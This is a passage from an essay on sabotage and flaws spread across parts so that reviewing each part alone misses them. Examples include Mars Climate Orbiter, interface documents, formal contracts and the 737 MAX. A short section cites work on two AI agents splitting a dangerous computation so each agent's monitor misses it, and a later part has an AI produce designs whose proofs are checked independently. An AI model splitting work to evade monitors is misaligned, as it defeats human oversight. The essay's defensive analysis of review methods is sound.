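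This may still be worthwhile, because 500 settings are plenty for most machines. The harder problem is that somebody must know matching settings are dangerous before dividing them. A reviewer who sees only one part gets no hint of the danger, because if the settings are random, the chance of a match is one in 1,000 whatever the first setting is.

Harbrecht and colleagues describe a practical problem with a similar structure. Sound reaches a car's passengers by nine routes, and the waves add up or cancel depending on their relative phase (how far one lags behind another). In their simplified version, all nine waves are equally strong, and the total must not exceed 1.5 times the strength of one. A standard approximation for waves with random phases suggests that about a fifth of all combinations are quiet enough. The boxes their search found held on average less than one ten-millionth of all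 combinations. The search finds only local optima, so larger boxes may exist, but no range of phases for a single wave keeps the total quiet regardless of the other waves.

### The comparison with secret sharing

Cryptographers can divide a secret into pieces that are useless alone. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) defines a scheme with n pieces and a threshold k. Anyone with k pieces can easily compute the secret, while k − 1 pieces leave every possible value equally likely.

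With a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is another point on that line. This example uses only the numbers 0 to 6, and counting returns to 0 after 6. If the secret is 3 and the randomly chosen slope is 2, the first piece is 3 + 2 = 5, and the second is 3 + 4 = 7, which becomes 0. Someone who has only the first piece knows that the secret plus the slope gives 5. Exactly one slope fits each of the seven possible secrets, and all slopes were equally likely, so this person has learned nothing about the secret. Someone with both pieces can work out the slope and then the secret.

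The same is true of two randomly chosen settings that must not match. A reviewer needs both settings to determine whether the system is safe, because either one alone gives no information about it. With a threshold of three pieces, any two also give no information, so a reviewer could examine every pair of parts and still learn nothing.

The comparison with secret sharing overstates how hard it is to find a flaw by reviewing a single part. A piece of a secret is a random number, but a feature of a subsystem has a purpose, so a reviewer can ask why a valve needs 0.9 seconds or why a program waits for one particular number. The comparison also understates how hard it is to review the whole. Shamir's method for recovering the secret is public and takes little work, but a reviewer who has every part of a plant still has to work out which features to compare and which physical effect connects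 them.

Franco and Gershenson make a similar distinction for AI agents. If two agents each run one piece of a dangerous computation, a monitor assigned to one agent has no access to the other piece, however good its analysis is. A monitor that reads both agents' records can combine the pieces, but it must still recognise what they compute. The agents may belong to different organisations, each with its own monitor.

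### Borderline cases

A defect inside one part usually stays dangerous whatever the rest of the design is like. A cracked weld leaks with any pump, so no acceptable change elsewhere removes the hazard. The Hyatt Regency walkway collapse is a less clear case. It needed both the weak connection and the second set of rods, which satisfies the second and third conditions. But the connection fell short of the building code even in the original arrangement, so the first condition fails. The collapse therefore counts as a defect in one part that an interaction made worse.

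In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts at once, as when a flood stops both the main pump and its spare. A distributed flaw can cause harm while every part works as specified. Ariane 5 lost both of its inertial units in a common-cause failure that resulted from a distributed flaw, unless a competent software reviewer should have rejected the unprotected conversion. In that case, the loss was due to a software defect. The two units count as one part here because they were copies of one design, and the new trajectory was the other part. A change to either would have saved the rocket.

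A hidden function with a rare trigger is complete within one part and runs when it receives a signal. The second agent in Franco and Gershenson's example is a borderline case, because its signal comes from another part that is harmless alone. They call the second agent safe in isolation, where it never receives a message. A reviewer who read its code or sent it every permitted number would find the dangerous program and could reject all such agents. This would also reject many safe pairs, as their proof implies, but nobody needs an agent that contains a dangerous program. By the first condition, the flaw is a hidden function in one part. It would be distributed if the second agent's program had an ordinary use and became dangerous only in combination with the first agent.

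Small losses of margin can also add up to a hazard. Kaloudi and Li list the loss of safety margins as a separate contributor to emergent risk and connect it with tight coupling, in which a change in one component quickly affects others. They also cite a mid-air collision over the Amazon, which they attribute to an unlucky combination of normal variations in performance.

The third condition separates such losses from distributed flaws, though not sharply. Suppose each of twenty parts is allowed up to 0.1 seconds of delay, and the total must stay within 1.2 seconds. If each adds 0.07 seconds, the total is 1.4 seconds, and eliminating any one part's delay would still leave it above 1.2. No feature is necessary to the hazard, so this is a general loss of margin. If each adds 0.061 seconds, the total is 1.22 seconds, and cutting any one part's delay to 0.04 would restore safety. All twenty features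 then meet the definition. Engineers can catch both cases by keeping a running total, as NASA does for mass and power, but this method doesn't work for flaws that depend on matching settings, because there is no quantity to add up.

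## What interface control documents can and cannot reveal

Engineers can keep a running total only of quantities that someone has written down, and they write most of them in interface control documents (ICDs). A part may violate its ICD, the ICD may omit a coupling between parts, or two parts may both comply with values that are unsafe together. Reviewers who compare parts with their ICDs can find violations, but they are unlikely to find an omitted coupling or an unsafe pair of values without knowledge from outside the documents.

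### How engineers agree on an ICD and check it

At NASA, several kinds of document can describe an interface. Interface requirements state what the connection must achieve, and the interface control document (ICD) records the design both sides have agreed on to achieve it. *Interface Management for a NASA Flight Project using Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE)* (Vipavetz, Shull and colleagues, 2016) describes the goal of interface management as identifying, defining, controlling and verifying interfaces.

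The custodian first sends out a draft for comment. Under the procedure that Lalli and colleagues recommend, reviewers have 30 working days to object and two weeks to respond to the proposed answers. Silence counts as agreement if the custodian warned reviewers that it would. An interface working group, whose members have authority to commit their organisations, settles the remaining disputes. According to INCOSE, the group also helps to identify interfaces and reviews change requests.

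Lalli and colleagues want the owners to sign the first official version early, when the drawings contain a tenth of the needed information. Both teams then work from the same incomplete package and can see what is missing. After that, anyone who wants a change has to describe it, justify it and estimate its effect on testing, cost and schedule. The custodian issues a notice that lists the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and who requested it.

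Before anyone signs, engineers analyse whether the two sides are compatible. For parts that bolt together, they add up dimensions and tolerances from a common reference point to check whether the largest permitted version of one part fits the smallest permitted version of the other. For a supplied service, they compare what the supplier can deliver with what the equipment needs. They can also check an entry against physics. In the cooling water example, water flowing at 6 gallons a minute warms by about 2.6 °F when it absorbs 2.25 kW, so the agreed flow is enough to carry the heat away.

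Once the parts exist, someone tests or measures each one against the ICD. Lalli and colleagues prefer that an independent third party do this, where one is available.

### Budgets and margins

Lalli and colleagues give an example budget for a launch control centre, whose air-conditioning must supply at least 12,820 cubic feet a minute. Six trunks carry the air, with minimum flows of 2,700, 1,620, 2,300, 3,400, 1,300 and 1,500, which add up to 12,820. The plant must also have 50 percent backup capability. The same air must remove at least 52.8 kW of heat, of which 1.3 kW is a reserve for launcher equipment.

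Part-by-part review can verify that a system stays within a limit on any quantity that adds across parts, such as mass, power, heat or consecutive delays, if engineers budget a share of the limit to each part. If the shares add up to no more than the limit and every part stays within its share, the total cannot exceed the limit, whichever versions of the parts are combined. The unallocated remainder is the margin.

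Reviewers can also use interface control documents to check the timing of separate events. In the Titan IV/Centaur example, the signal that arms the satellite's safety relay ends no later than 14 seconds after engine cutoff, even with both tolerances at their limits. A backup signal starts at 17 seconds, plus or minus half a second, so the two never overlap.

A hostile designer can exploit a tolerance budget that assumes errors are independent. Suppose four parts in a row may each be up to 1 mm too long. In the worst case, the row is 4 mm too long. Independent errors partly cancel, so a common statistical rule (the square root of the sum of the squares) gives only 2 mm. Engineers who budget for 2 mm can allow looser tolerances on each part. But a single designer who sets all four lengths can make every part 1 mm too long, and each part will still be within its tolerance. The row will then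 be 4 mm too long, so engineers must budget for the worst case to protect against such a designer.

### A part that violates its ICD: Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999. It should have passed 226 km above the surface, but later calculations put its closest approach at 57 km, which was too low to survive. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), it either broke up in the atmosphere or flew on into orbit around the Sun.

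Lockheed Martin operated the spacecraft from Denver, and JPL navigated it. The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels, which gradually sped up as sunlight pushed on the spacecraft. Small thrusters fired occasionally to let the wheels slow down. Each firing also changed the trajectory slightly, so the navigators needed to know its impulse, which is force multiplied by time. Ground software calculated the impulse and wrote it to a file for them.

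The project's software interface specification, which served as the ICD for this file, required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1. The navigators assumed that the file followed the specification and read this as 1 newton-second, so they underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45.

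NASA and its contractor missed the error at several points:

- **Before launch.** Neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly, according to a safety message from NASA (2009), and investigators found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test. The navigators who would use the file attended neither the preliminary nor the critical design review.
- **The first four months.** The files had so many format errors that the navigators did without them. They relied on emails announcing each firing and estimated the effects themselves.
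- **April 1999.** The navigators began to use the corrected files, and within a week they could see that the figures were too low. They could not easily tell by how much, because they measured speed along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to it.
- **The rest of the flight.** The spacecraft's own computer made the same calculation in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. They discussed the discrepancies by email and did not file a formal anomaly report.
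- **The last week.** The estimated closest approach fell to between 150 and 170 km, and then to 110 km about an hour before the orbiter fired its main engine. The limit for survival was 80 km. The team discussed an emergency correction but had not prepared one.

Engineers identified the wrong units on 29 September, six days after the loss.

A conformity check would have found the error with a single firing. If a thruster pushes with 10 newtons for 2 seconds, the file should contain 20, but this software would have written about 4.5. The tester has to work out the 20 independently, because 4.5 looks just as plausible. A check of the format alone would have passed the file, as happened in April. In a statement carried by SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed the loss more on its own systems engineering and checks than on the error itself. This seems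 fair, since the ICD specified the correct units.

The wrong units were a defect in one part, which a competent reviewer could have caught by checking the software against its specification. A designer who wrote both programs and the ICD would gain little from this kind of violation. If the ICD specifies one unit and the programs use different ones, at least one program violates the ICD, and an independent tester can show which. The designer could still run the tests and misreport the results, so someone else has to run them.

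### A coupling that the ICD leaves out

Nobody had explained to the same mission's navigators how the shape of the orbiter's solar array affected its trajectory. The array was asymmetrical, so sunlight tended to turn the spacecraft and its reaction wheels sped up quickly. As a result, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft by 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect, but they dropped the plan after later studies concluded that it was unnecessary, and they didn't tell the navigators. The extra firings multiplied the effect of the wrong units, and NASA concluded that both contributed to the loss. A file with the correct format and units would still not have shown the solar array's effect.

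Subsystems can also affect each other through a shared electrical ground, as in the failed Mercury-Redstone launch, or through heat, vibration and common pipes. The investigators of the orbiter's loss worried about two such routes in its sister craft, Mars Polar Lander. The lander's hydrazine fuel freezes at about 1 to 2 °C, and its fuel lines had been cold for most of the 11-month flight, so whether the engines would work could depend on when the operators switched on the heaters. The lander also had twelve thrusters that fired in pulses, and pressure waves in the fuel lines could, in an extreme case, leave some with almost no thrust and others with nearly twice the expected amount. The project team replied that it had simulated and tested these effects extensively, and JPL later attributed the lander's loss to the false touchdown signal.

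An N-squared chart helps engineers look for omissions, but nobody writes an ICD for a pair of parts whose cell is blank, even though those parts can affect each other through a third. In the spacecraft diagram, one of the twelve items is the structure. If the other eleven all attach to it, vibration can pass between any two of them, which makes 55 possible pairs. A computer can easily list these routes, but an engineer has to judge which carry enough vibration to matter.

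Lalli and colleagues describe a drawing of an electrical box that slides along a bracket until its connectors engage. The drawing is full of dimensions, but it doesn't show how the plate that holds the connectors lines up with the bracket. An engineer who tried to design the other side from this drawing would soon notice the omission. Designing from the drawing in this way works well for finding missing information that the parts need to fit together. It is less useful for finding a coupling that neither part needs, such as heat that leaks from one cabinet into the next, because both parts can be built and connected even if the documents omit it.

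Lalli and colleagues also advise engineers to control an interface only at the elements that meet there, with rare exceptions. This advice directs attention away from indirect routes between elements.

An omission does not prove intent, since honest engineers leave things out too. Reviewers may find an accidental omission by going through a checklist of physical effects for each pair of parts, or the team on the other side may complain that a figure it needs is missing. When one designer has designed both parts and written the ICD, there is no other team to complain, so reviewers need to search the drawings, wiring and layout for couplings. Someone who has not seen the designer's chart can fill in a new one from the drawings, and reviewers can then ask about every cell where the two disagree. Engineers can also separate parts physically so that there are fewer routes to search.

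### Agreed values that are unsafe together

Suppose the ICD for the controller and valve in the earlier example allows each a delay of 1 second, and each takes 0.9. The compatibility analysis shows that the valve can read the controller's signal, and the tests show that both parts meet their limits. Every check passes, although the total delay is 1.8 seconds and the vessel is safe only up to 1.2.

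To find this fault, a reviewer needs the 1.2-second figure, which comes from an analysis of the vessel. If the fault is accidental, the ICD at least lists both delays, so someone who knows the vessel can add them up, and a timing budget with the right total would prevent the problem. A formal contract between the two parts would also solve it.

This fault is much harder to find when there is a single designer, because the limits are part of the design under review. Independent testing works well against violations, but here it only confirms that the parts meet the limits the designer chose. Someone else therefore has to derive the limits from the hazards of the whole system. Reviewers can also question limits that are wider than the parts seem to need. If the valve opens in 0.2 seconds in every test, they can ask why the ICD allows a full second. There may be a good reason, such as wear or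 cold weather, but the designer then has to state it, and the reviewers can check it.

### The case for ICDs

Despite these weaknesses, ICDs are still of some use against a designer intent on sabotage, because they oblige the designer to commit to specific values. Other people can then check those values against physics, test results and each other. A simple measurement could contradict a false value. Without a written limit, reviewers might see nothing wrong in the same measurement.

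ICDs also make later deviations provable. Because the orbiter's specification required newton-seconds, investigators could identify which software was wrong. Without that requirement, each team could have defended its own units. A designer who wants to replace an approved part must keep within the agreed limits or make a recorded request to change them.

Budgets go further because they rule out bad combinations of parts in advance. A worst-case heat budget prevents overheating even if nobody has thought of the particular set of parts that would cause it, provided that the total is right and the heat has no other source. This holds whether the combination is accidental or deliberate.

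All three benefits depend on who controls the documents. If the designer can change an ICD alone, or is the only person who measures the parts, the record shows little except that the designer has been consistent. NASA requires unanimous approval for interfaces that all sides must approve, but this is a weak check if the same designer is on every side.

### How complete ICDs are in practice

The best evidence on whether ICDs are complete comes from engineers' opinions. In *System and Software architecting harmonization practices in ultra-large-scale Systems of Systems*, Cadavid, Avgeriou and colleagues (2022) surveyed 46 engineers on the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope project in South Africa and Western Australia. Eleven international consortia had designed its subsystems, using ICDs to define the interfaces between them. The engineers were mostly positive about how well the ICDs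 captured what each side expected of the other, at least after the critical design review. They were more negative about lower-level hardware-software interfaces when separate teams worked on the two sides.

The researchers also asked what the ICDs lacked and received 29 answers. In ten, respondents wanted more context on how the subsystems would work together, including what passes between them over time, in which states an operation is allowed, and how to handle errors. In four, they named particular ICDs that were vague or incomplete. Other complaints were that teams had not updated the ICDs as the design progressed, that the people writing them often lacked experience, and that some teams relied on unofficial ICDs, not all of them documented. The same researchers had found a similar lack of detail about changing behaviour in an earlier study of LOFAR, another radio telescope. This gap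 is worrying because the failures of Mars Polar Lander and Mercury-Redstone 1 both depended on timing.

The engineers consulted for *Documentation-as-code for Interface Control Document Management in Systems of Systems* (2022) said that interface control documents often omit critical details, particularly about hardware, which leads people to make risky assumptions or rely on informal exchanges. They also noted that hardware and software engineers use similar terms to mean different things. In *A Field Study on the Elicitation and Classification of Defects* (2016), interviewees reported incompatible interfaces and incomplete or inconsistent specifications in every setting, from embedded controllers to information systems.

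None of these studies counted the couplings in a finished system and compared them with its ICDs, so they cannot show what share the ICDs omit. Surveys also miss omitted couplings that have not yet caused trouble, because engineers can report only the gaps they have noticed.

Some engineers on the Square Kilometre Array now write the interface in a machine-readable form and automatically generate key components for both sides from it. This should prevent errors like the orbiter's, because both sides get their units from the same source. But a wrong value in that source will reach both sides, and they will still agree.

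## When proofs about the parts add up to a proof about the whole

A mathematical proof can reveal a wrong value that both sides of an interface have agreed on, because it checks the agreed values against a statement of what the whole system must do. Engineers can often build this proof from smaller proofs about the parts, so each team can still work mostly alone. The method works only if the statement about the whole system is the right one, and it fails for some kinds of properties.

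### Contracts and the rule for combining them

A contract is a formal statement of what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) define it more abstractly as a set of correct implementations and a set of environments in which they may be used. They argue that designers constantly rely on hidden assumptions about other parts, and that writing contracts forces designers to state them. They list missing information about interference through shared resources as a recurrent cause of trouble between manufacturers and suppliers.

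For example, a power supply might run a device that always draws 88 watts, so the device draws more current when the voltage falls. At 11 volts it draws 8 amperes.

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | mains power is on, current is at most 10 A | voltage is at least 11 V |
| Device | voltage is at least 11 V | current is at most 8 A |
| Both together | mains power is on | voltage is at least 11 V |

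Lamport (1998), in *Composition*, gives a rule for two parts. Let E be the assumption about the outside world, A₁ and A₂ the parts' assumptions, G₁ and G₂ their guarantees, and G the property wanted of the whole. Engineers have to show that

E and G₁ and G₂ together imply A₁ and A₂ and G.

If each part also fulfils its contract, the whole has property G whenever E is true. In the example, the supply provides the 11 volts the device needs, and the device's 8 amperes are within the supply's limit of 10. An engineer can check this without knowing how either part works inside. The rule also requires, roughly, that the parts control separate outputs and that the properties are of a kind explained below.

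*Interface Theories for Component-Based Design* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2001) takes a related approach. It distinguishes a model of how a component behaves in any environment from a model of what the component expects of its environment, which it calls an interface model. Some interface models also specify the order of events, such as which command must come first. The engineers on the Square Kilometre Array wanted this kind of information in their interface control documents (ICDs).

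### The trouble with circular assumptions

The supply keeps up its voltage because the device limits its current, and vice versa. This reasoning looks circular, and it is if the contracts are carelessly written. Suppose the supply is required only to keep the voltage above 11 volts at all times if the current always stays within 10 amperes, and the device is required only to keep the current within 10 amperes at all times if the voltage always stays above 11 volts. The voltage could then fall to 5 volts while the current rises to 17.6 amperes, and neither part would have broken its contract, because each contract's assumption would be false.

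Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, solve this by requiring each guarantee to outlast its assumption. If the assumption has held through step n, the guarantee must hold through step n + 1. The proof then goes through time one step at a time:

1. Nothing has gone wrong before the first step, so both guarantees hold at the first step.
2. Suppose both have held through step n. The voltage has been at least 11 volts, so the device must keep its current within 8 amperes through step n + 1.
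3. The current has also been within 10 amperes, so the supply must keep its voltage at 11 volts or more through step n + 1.
4. Both guarantees therefore hold at every step, as long as the mains power stays on.

The voltage can collapse only if one part breaks its guarantee first, while its assumption still holds. An engineer has to justify the extra step, which is a claim about the hardware. For example, a capacitor might keep the voltage up for a moment after the current rises.

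This argument fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Abadi and Lamport describe two programs with variables c and d, which both start at 0. One repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Each program can guarantee that its variable stays at 0 if the other's does, and together they do keep both at 0. Each can also guarantee that its variable will eventually equal 1 if the other's eventually does, but when they run together, both variables stay at 0 forever. A controller and a valve could get stuck in the same way if the controller waits for the valve to report and the valve waits for the controller's command.

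Logicians call a property a safety property if it can be false only when something violates it at a particular moment. This technical meaning is separate from freedom from harm. "The voltage never falls below 11 volts" is a safety property, while "the valve eventually opens" is not, because at every moment the valve might still open later. Engineers can usually avoid the problem by setting a deadline. If c must equal 1 within five steps, a program that only copies zeros breaks its own contract at the deadline, and a reviewer can see this by examining that program alone.

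### Contracts for the controller and valve

In the earlier example, the ICD allowed the controller and the valve a delay of 1 second each. An engineer who tries to prove the vessel safe from those limits will fail, because the two delays can total 2 seconds and only 1.2 are permitted. The failed proof reveals the problem before anyone builds a part, even if the same designer wrote both limits.

Contracts can also reject fewer safe designs than fixed limits do. If a valve takes 0.9 seconds to open, its contract can assume that the command arrives within 0.3 seconds of the pressure rise and guarantee an open valve by 1.2 seconds. If a valve takes 0.2 seconds, its contract can allow the controller a full second. Each designer states what their part needs, and a reviewer compares the controller's guarantee with the valve's assumption. Because the reviewer is judging the pair, the accepted designs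 are not limited to the product sets that separate approvals produce. The comparison still takes much less work than reviewing both designs in full.

### Dividing a system requirement among components

Engineers usually start with a requirement for the whole system and have to divide it among the parts. *Designing Critical Systems using Hierarchical STPA and Event-B*, by Salehi Fathabadi, Snook and colleagues, shows how to do this for Tokeneer, an access control system for a secure enclave. STPA is a method of hazard analysis, and Event-B is a modelling method in which the modeller starts with an abstract description and adds detail in steps. The Rodin software generates the conditions under which each more detailed model stays within the behaviour of the previous one, and tries to prove them.

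The first model contains only people and the enclave. Its security requirement is that everyone inside is always authorised. A person may enter only if authorised, and with that condition Rodin proves the requirement.

The next model adds a door, and a person may now enter if the door is open. Proving in Rodin that this condition is no weaker than the original requires that everyone standing at the door be authorised whenever it is open. The researchers had not thought about this before. They added it to the model, along with a rule that people approach the door only when it is closed. When they then ran a scenario with an unauthorised person outside, an authorised person inside could no longer open the door to leave.

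They replaced the assumption with a more realistic one. Unauthorised people may now stand at an open door, but an authorised person will be inside or at the door and will stop them from entering. The model includes an event for unauthorised entry, which can happen only when no authorised person is there. The new assumption rules out that situation while the door is open, so the event never happens in the model.

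The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone would stop an intruder. A guard might hold the door open for a stranger out of politeness. The exercise was still useful because it exposed a hidden assumption about people, which a security manager can judge. Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues then divided the secure door into a door, a secure lock and an alarm, and the secure lock into a lock, a card and a fingerprint reader, so that they could trace each component's requirement back to the original one.

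Engineers can also work in the other direction, from proved parts to a larger system. In *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues describe a technique for including one Event-B model in another without repeating its proofs. Their example is a system that plans missions for unmanned boats, underwater vehicles and aircraft. The vehicles have no collision avoidance of their own, so avoiding collisions depends mainly on the plans the system sends them. A reviewer who examined only one vehicle could not establish that the fleet avoids collisions.

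### Confidentiality can be lost when systems are connected

In the 1980s, computer security researchers hoped to build large secure systems by connecting small ones they had proved secure. One property they used was noninterference. SRI's *Computer security theory of noninterference* defines one group of users as not interfering with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second later sees. A related property, nondeducibility, suits systems that make random choices. It holds if someone who sees the public outputs cannot rule out any possible secret input.

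McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, studied whether security properties still hold when systems are connected. Nondeducibility does not, and a small example shows why. It has two machines, and every secret value is 0 or 1.

1. The first machine receives a secret s from a user. It picks m at random and sends it secretly to the second machine.
2. The second machine picks n at random and sends it secretly to the first. It then announces publicly whether m + n is odd or even.
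3. The first machine announces publicly whether s + m + n is odd or even.

Each machine passes when checked alone. The first machine's secret inputs are s and n, and because m is random, its announcement is odd half the time whatever the values of s and n. The second machine's only secret input is m, which the random n hides in the same way. But anyone who hears both announcements learns s, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

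The leak depends on messages passing in both directions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connection when there is no feedback, and gave a way to preserve it when there is feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes a stricter property, restrictiveness, which a connected system has if each of its parts does. Designers can therefore make some confidentiality properties compose, but they have to choose the property with composition in mind.

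Safety properties behave better because they apply to one run of a system at a time. Every run of the connected system is also a possible run of each part, as Abadi and Lamport make explicit in their mathematics. Anything true of every run of a part therefore stays true after engineers connect it to something else. If the first machine on its own never announces anything before it has received n, it still won't once connected, whatever the second machine does.

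Confidentiality depends on which other runs are possible. A run in which the machine outputs "odd" while s is 0 reveals nothing, as long as the same public outputs could also have occurred with s equal to 1. Connecting the machines removes some runs, including those that kept s ambiguous. Once the second machine has output "odd", the first can output "odd" only if s is 0. *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* (McLean, 1996) places such requirements outside the usual classification, which covers properties of single runs. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later called them hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs.

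Most of the physical hazards discussed so far, such as a vessel bursting or two machines running at the same speed, each occur within a single run of the system. Proofs about the parts can therefore rule out these hazards in principle. Proving that data cannot leak from a system needs more care, because the whole system may leak even if the proofs for its parts are all correct.

### How large a design can engineers prove correct?

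Lamport helped develop the theory but later became sceptical of it. He argued that splitting a proof by component usually rearranges the same steps and adds work, since somebody has to invent and check the assumptions. He allowed two exceptions: components that engineers will reuse in several systems, and parts small enough for a computer to check all their behaviours.

In 1997, Lamport estimated that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the system's description. He compared a typical published algorithm for managing computer memory, described in 50 lines, with a similar protocol for a new computer, described in 1,900. The second description is 38 times as long, so he expected its proof to be about 1,500 times as long. He concluded that a complete design would almost always be too complicated to prove correct, so engineers would have to work with a simplified model.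 Better software has since reduced the labour, but more detailed descriptions still take more effort to prove correct.

The method works well on designs with a repeating structure. Robert Kurshan and Lamport used it in 1993 to verify a multiplier circuit in which each larger multiplier is built from four that handle numbers half as long. They needed to show that the smallest multiplier works and that four correct ones make a correct larger one. The same argument covers 64-bit numbers and longer ones. A power plant has little such repetition, and its pumps and pipes are harder to describe exactly than a circuit's logic.

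### What a proof covers when the designer is hostile

A proof covers every combination in the model, however rare. In the earlier example, a system was unsafe only when two settings, each with a thousand possible values, matched. A tester trying random combinations would need about a thousand attempts on average to find a match, or about a million if each setting had a million values. In both cases, an attempt to prove that the settings never match would fail unless the parts' contracts ruled out a match. Making the trigger rarer therefore doesn't help a designer get an unsafe system past the proof, as long as the model includes the settings and their effect.

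The proof covers only what the model includes. As Lamport writes, "a proof cannot detect errors in omitted details." Suppose the device in the first example sits above the power supply and heats it, and the supply can deliver only 7 amperes when hot. The contracts don't mention temperature, so the proof remains valid even though the supply no longer fulfils its contract. Engineers who modelled the two prongs of the Mercury-Redstone plug as a single switch could have proved that the engine would keep running. Abadi and Lamport give an example from electronics, where a circuit designed for inputs of 0 and 1 may receive a voltage halfway between, which a model containing only zeros and ones cannot represent.

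A hostile designer could also exploit a contract's assumptions. *A Logical View of Composition* sets out the principle that a system has no obligations when its environment operates incorrectly. If a contract assumes a temperature between 20 and 25 °C, the component may do anything at 26 °C without violating it. In the extreme case, if an assumption is impossible to satisfy, any guarantee is easy to prove. Reviewers should therefore check that the component's actual surroundings satisfy the assumptions, including in hot weather, during maintenance and after a fault.

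When engineers combine contracts, they prove each part's assumptions from the other parts' guarantees and the assumption about the outside world. Reviewers then need to trust only the statement about the whole, that outside assumption, and the evidence that each part fulfils its contract. An AI system could therefore design the parts, write the contracts between them and produce the proofs, and a separate program could check every step. If the system chose a bad contract between two parts, the proof would fail.

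Someone independent of the designer needs to write the top-level property. Otherwise the designer can choose one that is true but does not prevent an explosion, such as that the vessel's total delay is at most 2 seconds, and prove it correctly. The people who would be harmed, or engineers and regulators acting for them, should set the limit, which here is 1.2 seconds. They should also write or approve the outside assumptions and the model of the physical surroundings, because a proof can depend on these, as the Tokeneer proof depended on how the model described people at a door. Someone independent of the designer then has to compare the model with the hardware as built and look for couplings that the model omits.

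## The 737 MAX: a function reviewed in fragments

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after takeoff, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Neither crash involved sabotage. In both cases a false sensor reading set off an automatic function that pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified the aircraft in 2017, nearly five years after Boeing applied. In that time, nobody had analysed the function as a whole, together with the sensor it relied on and the pilots who would have to respond.

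### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines are larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 NG, and sit higher and farther forward. The FAA (2020) explains that in tight turns and near a stall, these engines would make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS activates when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, exceeds a threshold. It then tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder on the column.

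The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but the original MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor kept reporting a high angle that wasn't real, the following could happen:

1. MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The full movement takes about nine seconds.
2. The pilot presses the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which overrides MCAS and moves the stabilizer back.
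3. The pilot releases the switch, and this resets MCAS. Five seconds later it responds to the same false angle with another push, regardless of where the stabilizer already is.
4. The cycle repeats. If MCAS adds 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot removes only 1.5, the stabilizer is 3 degrees out of position after three rounds. Eventually the pilot can no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the hinged surface that the control column moves.

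The pilots could stop MCAS with two cutout switches, but these also disabled the electric trim. They then had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes harder as the aircraft flies faster and the stabilizer gets further out of position.

The same false reading could also set off the stall warning and make the airspeed display unreliable, so the pilots had several problems to interpret at once. A message on their displays should have told them that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant the message to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

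The crew on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight faced the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely at their destination. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew could handle the failure without knowing about it beforehand. The second aircraft crashed just over four months after the first.

### How MCAS grew after its safety analysis

In 2019 the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents their findings.

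MCAS at first acted only at high speed, as it did on a Boeing military tanker. Flight tests of the MAX then revealed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further.

Boeing's failure analysis covered Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The review team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case and decided that the analysis needed no update. Around the time of Revision D, in early 2016, the description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual, and no formal process ensured that all the disciplines involved agreed.

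### Assumptions about pilots and sensors

Boeing's safety case depended on how quickly pilots would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allows 1 second to recognise a malfunction and 3 seconds to react. In those 4 seconds, MCAS moves the stabilizer by 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. A full MCAS command at low speed moves the stabilizer more than twice as far.

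The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these times. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which malfunction is coming, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much slower responses. Boeing also concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct the stabilizer after each.

The analysis of sensor failures had a different weakness. Boeing considered one worst case, in which the angle-of-attack signal is lost on one side and wrong on the other. It had already rated this case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. That reasoning makes sense for severity but not for probability. Engineers might accept a catastrophe that requires two independent sensor failures, because these rarely coincide. But MCAS made a single sensor failure dangerous too.

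Boeing's assessment also multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by 1 in 1,000, the chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range. With this factor, a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could meet a requirement of 1 in 10 million. The review team objected that the factor was meant for choosing flight tests and that using it here was not standard industry practice.

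### Why the reviewers did not see the whole function

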